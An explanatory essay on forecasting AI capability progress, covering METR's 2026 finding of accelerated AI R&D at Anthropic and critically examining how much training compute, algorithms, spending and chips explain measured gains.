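A trend line goes wrong when one of the causes behind it changes, which may have happened at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusually deep access to the company. Mowshowitz reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3x to 3x. A forecast that extended Anthropic's old trend for a year from October 2025 would have fallen short by about a year of progress at the old pace, or by four months to two years across the interval.

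Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds that greater use of AI in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.2 times its old rate without that increase in AI use.

Separating causes should help most in this situation. A model with a feedback loop between AI and research can represent an acceleration that a straight line can't. Forecasters can also use it to decide what to measure before the change shows up in released models. Mowshowitz notes that the case for an acceleration is weaker when based only on public models, and that including Anthropic's internal ones raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

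But people who understood the mechanism, and so knew which way the trend might bend, still underestimated how far it would. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has studied this feedback loop, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

The 2x figure is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

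The same reasoning applies to a slowdown. If AI companies announced that they would halve the growth of their computing budgets, METR's trend line would still give the same forecast. A model such as Whitfill and colleagues' could at least estimate the resulting delay. Without such news, a recent trend is usually the better starting point for forecasting the next year or so, because it already includes the combined effect of every driver, and the forecaster doesn't need to know details such as what GPT-4 cost.

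Most forecasts of general AI concern dates that haven't arrived, so they can't yet be used to judge which method is better. One tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The institute found no consistent relation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on long-term risks, so that accuracy can't be used to tell who is right about such distant matters.

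Forecasts of distant events can also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked superforecasters directly for the probability of transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, their median was 3.75%. With their forecasts as inputs, Cotra's model gave about 35% and Epoch AI's Direct Approach gave 53%. These answers needn't agree, because there could be enough compute without an economic boom. Nobody will be able to score any of the three for decades, unless the boom comes early.

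## Which factors have predicted progress best

Of the inputs researchers have measured, training compute has the best record of predicting which models will score higher. But the best-known estimate of its importance at the frontier is stated with much too much confidence. The trend in training compute also did not predict GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 or the acceleration in 2024. Researchers have hardly tested most of the other inputs.

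### What a fair test needs

Forecasters can be wrong about an input that matters, so their record doesn't show which inputs matter. To test how well an input predicts progress, researchers have to measure it independently of the outcome and before they know the outcome. This is possible for training compute, because a developer who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can calculate it before the model is evaluated. It usually isn't possible for algorithmic efficiency, because researchers infer it from the outcome.

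Anyone estimating an input's effect also has to separate it from the passage of time. Training compute for leading models has grown by about 5x a year, and the best ECI score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. Because both trends are steady, plotting the score against the logarithm of compute would give almost a straight line even if compute had no effect. The same is true of the number of AI papers, or anything else that grows by a steady percentage each year.

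One way around this is to compare models that came out at about the same time but used different amounts of compute. Another is to run an experiment that changes only the compute. A sudden break in an input's trend also helps, because capability should then change too if the input matters.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared models from the same period. They collected 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted this equation:

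ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing. The left side, called the log-odds, is 0 at a score of 50%, 1.1 at 75% and 2.2 at 90%, so equal increases in log-odds produce smaller gains in the score near the top.

The period term represents methods that developers had generally adopted by a given date, which Mertens and colleagues call shared algorithmic progress. They divided the 30 months into three periods. The developer term represents a company's lasting advantage over others, its "secret sauce". The remainder is whatever is specific to one model.

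The estimate of β is 0.79, so a model with ten times the compute gains 0.79 in log-odds, enough to go from 50% to 69%. The equation has separate terms for period and developer, so this slope doesn't simply reflect newer models being both larger and better.

Dividing the period term by β converts it into compute. For the last period, this gives 10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5, so matching a model from that period would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in the first period. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5x a year, close to the older estimates of 3x.

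The 7.5x estimate is imprecise. If β were two standard errors higher or lower, the same period term would translate to 3.9x or 51x. The term for the middle period, 0.702, is almost the same as the term for the last one. Taken literally, these terms imply that all the shared progress happened between the first two periods, which is hard to believe.

Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory, to find out how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. The factors overlap (big companies train bigger models, for instance), so a factor's apparent contribution depends on which factors are already in the regression. The method therefore adds the factors in every possible order and averages each one's contribution.

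Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation, release date alone explains 20%, and the two together explain 45%. Compute adds 40 points if it is counted first and 25 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 32.5%. Release date adds 20 points if it is counted first and 5 if it is counted second, so its share is 12.5%. The two shares add up to the 45% that both factors explain together.

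Compute explained 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Developer and period together explained about 21%, and the other 47% was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from major developers, compute's share rose to 45%. Shared algorithmic progress explained only 3% to 10%, depending on the sample.

Algorithms may matter a lot despite that low share, because a factor can explain much of the variation only if it varies a lot in the sample. The models span just two and a half years, but those at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If the sample instead covered a decade of models trained with the same amount of compute, compute would explain almost none of the variation.

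Many of the 809 models are also versions of one another. The dataset includes 770 models from a public leaderboard, built on 211 base models, and each version usually has the same compute figure as its base. The 47% therefore includes most of the effect of differences in later training, and the dataset has fewer than 809 independent observations.

### The estimate for the frontier

The paper claims that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. This estimate comes from comparing the best model in the data for the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best for the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds.

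| Component | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |

(The components add up to 2.6 because of rounding.)

By this calculation, compute accounts for more than 100% of the gain. The 80% to 90% figure is compute's share of each model's score, which rose from 77% for Llama 2 to 88% for GPT-4.5. That share depends on an arbitrary choice of zero for log compute. The change between the two models is better evidence because it does not depend on that choice.

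But the change depends on a 5,000-fold rise in compute, from 8 × 10²³ FLOP to 4 × 10²⁷. At 5x a year, compute would have grown 25-fold in two years, and only 13-fold in the 19 months between the two releases. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the largest runs grew about 4x a year over the past decade, and at that rate compute would have grown 9-fold in those 19 months.

Part of the discrepancy comes from the starting point, Llama 2 70B, which was not the best model when Meta released it in July 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, trained with about 25 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate.

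The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is even more doubtful. OpenAI hasn't published it, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai and acknowledged that such estimates are very uncertain. The estimate is almost 200 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Each new generation of GPT models used to take about 100 times the compute of the last, so one might expect a half-step such as GPT-4.5 to take about ten times as much as GPT-4.

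The −1.3 in the table is another reason for caution. Mertens and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4.5 being inefficient by OpenAI's standards. That may be right, but an overestimate of the model's compute would have the same effect. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth of the estimated compute, 0.79 would move from the compute row to the last row.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and report that compute is still the dominant factor. With those estimates excluded, the best model in the last period is DeepSeek V3, which used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2. The paper's table gives a total gain of 2.5, but this appears to be an error because the two scores, 30.2% and 73.2%, are 1.8 apart in log-odds, and the listed components add up to only 1.2.

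The compute figure for DeepSeek V3 also seems to be wrong. It matches the formula's result for all 671 billion parameters, but the model's mixture-of-experts design uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only those gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just four times as much as Llama 2.

The result also depends on the slope, which is 0.47 instead of 0.79 for the 61 largest models from major developers, a group that includes frontier models. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

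| Rise in compute | Where it comes from | Gain from compute | Gain from shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000x | GPT-4.5, outside estimate | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 80x | DeepSeek V3, all parameters | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 13x | 5x a year for 19 months | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 13x | The same, with the slope for large models | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4x | DeepSeek V3, active parameters | 0.5 | 0.7 |

These calculations are rough, because correcting the compute of every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope. But they show that compute's large lead over shared progress depends almost entirely on the 5,000x figure. With more plausible figures, the two contribute similar amounts, roughly as in the usual accounting of effective compute.

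Mertens and colleagues also ran the analysis on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Shared algorithmic progress was worth 11x on these problems, and compute accounted for about 75% of the best model's score at both dates. This helps check whether the results depend on the choice of benchmark, but it doesn't check the compute figures, because the mathematics analysis relies on the same kind of outside estimates.

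The data also end just as reasoning models were becoming dominant at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of these models because their formula doesn't count the compute a model uses when answering. The formula also leaves out much of the compute used for reinforcement learning. When they included the ten models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although compute was still the largest factor.

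### Cheaper models below the frontier

Compute matters much less for reaching a level that other models have already reached. Google's Flan-UL2 scored about 17% on MMLU-Pro, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18% with a fiftieth of the compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute this fiftyfold reduction about equally to shared progress and to the developers' own methods. If small developers are included, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of almost 8,000.

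They also found large differences between companies in how efficiently their models used compute. Microsoft's models were 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient.

Part of this efficiency comes from compute that the formula leaves out. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking and distilling a 15-billion-parameter model, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, more than five times as much as Flan-UL2. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by larger models.

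### Evidence from chess to weather forecasting

In an earlier study, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked for the same relationship in five other uses of computers. They compared performance with computing power, in some cases over several decades.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
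| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by about 0.3°F | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

A lead of 240 rating points means that the stronger player wins about 80% of the available points. In every field, each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by roughly the same amount. Language models show the same pattern, so it is less likely to be an accident of one benchmark.

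The percentages in the last column overstate how much computing power contributed. Only the oil analysis removed the trend over time. In the other fields, the effect attributed to computing power includes any better algorithms that arrived alongside faster computers. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this by describing their result as including the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power.

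Chess shows how large the overlap can be. Better programs must have contributed far more than the 12% of the variation that computing power seems to leave unexplained. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed vastly more computing power to do that a few years later.

The protein-folding result is weaker still. Only five of about 200 papers reported enough detail to estimate the computing power used. One of those five described DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which had a new design as well as more compute.

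There is better evidence that computing power caused some of the gains. The US weather service tests whether a forecast improves when its computers run longer than the schedule normally allows. If two hours of calculation give a better forecast than one, a machine twice as fast should produce that better forecast in one hour. The test changes little besides computing power. Thompson and colleagues also point out that organisations spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster machines. This spending shows that the buyers expected a benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit was.

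Deep Blue's designers used computing power to predict progress in chess. In 1995 they reported that making a machine ten times as fast raised its rating by about 200 points, and they used this figure to plan the hardware they would need to beat Kasparov. They won in 1997, and Thompson and colleagues later reached a similar estimate of 242 points. This is only one success, but the designers had measured the effect of speed before they knew the result.

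Computing power explains much less of the progress in Go. In 2006, programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible games, and programs suddenly became much stronger. Two years later, the developers of a program called MoGo ran it on a supercomputer. The better algorithm came first and made extra computing power worth paying for, so a regression on computing power alone would attribute some of the algorithm's effect to the supercomputer.

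### What researchers believe

In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers to estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if any one input had been reduced.

| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Computing costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 50% |
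| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |

The losses add up to well over 100%, which makes sense if progress needs both data and computing power, because losing either one can then remove a large part of it.

A bigger problem is that the hypothetical cuts differ in size. If computing costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20, a dollar buys a quarter as much computing, or two halvings. The funding question involves only one halving of the budget. Spread evenly over its two halvings, the loss from costlier computing is 30 points per halving, slightly less than the 35 points for funding. Cheap computing may have ranked first only because its cut was larger.

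The examples in the questionnaire may also have influenced the answers, because people often give answers close to a number they have just read. AI Impacts gave 75 as the example answer for someone who thought progress was proportional to computing per dollar, and 50 for someone who thought it was proportional to the number of researchers. The only example for the questions about data, funding and algorithms was 20.

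*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants in total. Respondents still thought cheaper computing had mattered most, but algorithms, which had tied for second place in 2022, fell into the bottom group with researcher effort. The two surveys were 14 months apart and covered almost the same decade, so opinions changed even though the history being judged was nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also found suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100%, and think some respondents may have misunderstood the question.

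Opinion is weaker evidence than measurement here because nobody has observed how AI would have progressed over a decade with half as many researchers. Knowing the field well is of limited help because companies keep many of their budgets and training runs secret. The surveys may also miss the people most likely to know these details. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), frontier companies were probably under-represented in the latest round, in December 2024, because they publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey drew its sample.

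Survey answers can depend heavily on wording. In that round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. Given that 56-year gap, the difference between 50% for data and 35% for funding means very little.

Grace and colleagues note that survey respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, which counts against the idea that a single input explains nearly all progress.

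### GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5

GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 even though it was probably trained with less compute, which is a problem for anyone who predicts capability from training compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 leads on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so the compute comparison relies on outside estimates.

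Adding the usual trend in algorithmic efficiency doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose GPT-5, which came out just over five months after GPT-4.5, took half as much compute. If efficiency grew by 3x a year, it rose about 1.6-fold in that time, so GPT-5 would have had about 20% less effective compute than GPT-4.5. At 10x a year, GPT-5 would have had about 40% more, which would add only around two ECI points.

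Another measure of compute did offer a warning, however. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published charts showing that the model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation used for each answer. A forecaster could have expected from this that a smaller training run would produce a better model, though the charts didn't show how much better it would be in other subjects.

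GPT-5 is therefore stronger evidence against the usual way of counting compute than against the importance of compute. OpenAI may have used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 if the total includes experiments, synthetic data and the computation used to answer users, but outsiders can't check because the company hasn't published the figures.

### The acceleration of 2024

Growth in the ECI sped up by about 90% in April 2024. If the index now rises by 14 points a year, it must have risen by about 7 a year before, so a forecast that extended the old trend would have been roughly 7 points too low after one year.

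| Input | What happened around that time |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | Grew by about 5x a year, with no known jump |
| Price-performance of AI chips | Barely moved until mid-2024, then rose |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Researchers have no yearly series that is independent of capability |
| Spending on AI chips | Nvidia's data-centre sales more than quadrupled in nine months |

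Neither training compute nor price-performance predicted the acceleration. The most likely cause is reasoning training, since the best models without it have kept improving at close to the old rate. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because developers moved staff and compute to reasoning models and had less reason to improve the others.

The dates don't match perfectly either, since OpenAI released the first reasoning model five months after the estimated change in the ECI. But with few leading models each year, an estimate of when a trend changed can easily be off by several months. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up in October 2024, which is closer to the model's release.

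Chip sales did jump beforehand. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $4.3 billion in the three months to April 2023 to $18.4 billion in the three months to January 2024. Developers could have used the new chips for the experiments that led to reasoning models. In that case, total research compute would have grown faster even though the largest training runs stayed on their old trend.

This explanation is plausible, but it was made in hindsight from one event. Many of the chips went to companies that wanted to run AI products rather than develop better models. The sales figures also gave no indication of which new training method researchers would find. A convincing test would use chip sales to predict the next change in the pace of progress.

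### Why funding and chip-making hardly appear

None of these regressions includes a term for social acceptance or for spillovers such as cheaper chips. Both affect capability largely through compute. Nvidia's sales, for example, grew in 2023 because investors and customers had become willing to pay for AI after ChatGPT. A regression that includes compute therefore counts everything these factors contributed as part of compute's effect.

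If a company doubles its budget and trains a model with twice the compute, Mertens and colleagues' equation attributes the whole gain in performance to compute. Adding budget as another term would hardly change this, because two models trained with the same compute should perform about equally well whatever their developers' budgets. The budget would look irrelevant even though it had paid for the extra compute.

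At Genewein and colleagues' growth rates, larger investments account for 69% of the growth in compute and better hardware for 31%, measured in logarithms. If compute contributed 0.9 to the frontier gain, as in the 13x case, about 0.6 came from spending and 0.3 from better chips. This calculation doesn't measure how much less capable models would have been if investors had refused to pay.

Datasets of finished models are poorly suited to that question. Each of the 809 models exists because somebody paid for it and no government prevented it. The data leave out projects that never found funding, so researchers can't use them to measure how much progress is lost when a project is refused.

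Spending and performance also influence each other. When the US weather service shows that extra computing improves its forecasts, it uses the results to help argue for a larger budget. A correlation between spending and performance would reflect both effects.

Chess is a rare case in which willingness to pay fell and progress continued. According to Thompson and colleagues, the cost of chess computers peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov and has fallen since, because developers preferred cheaper systems once they had beaten the champion. Programs kept improving, and by 2021 the best one, Stockfish, had a rating of 3547. That is 665 points above the highest rating any person has reached, although people and programs are rated on separate lists. Cheaper processors and better software had more than offset the drop in spending.

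Most of the recent growth in training compute has come from higher spending, so developers of frontier language models depend on their funders.
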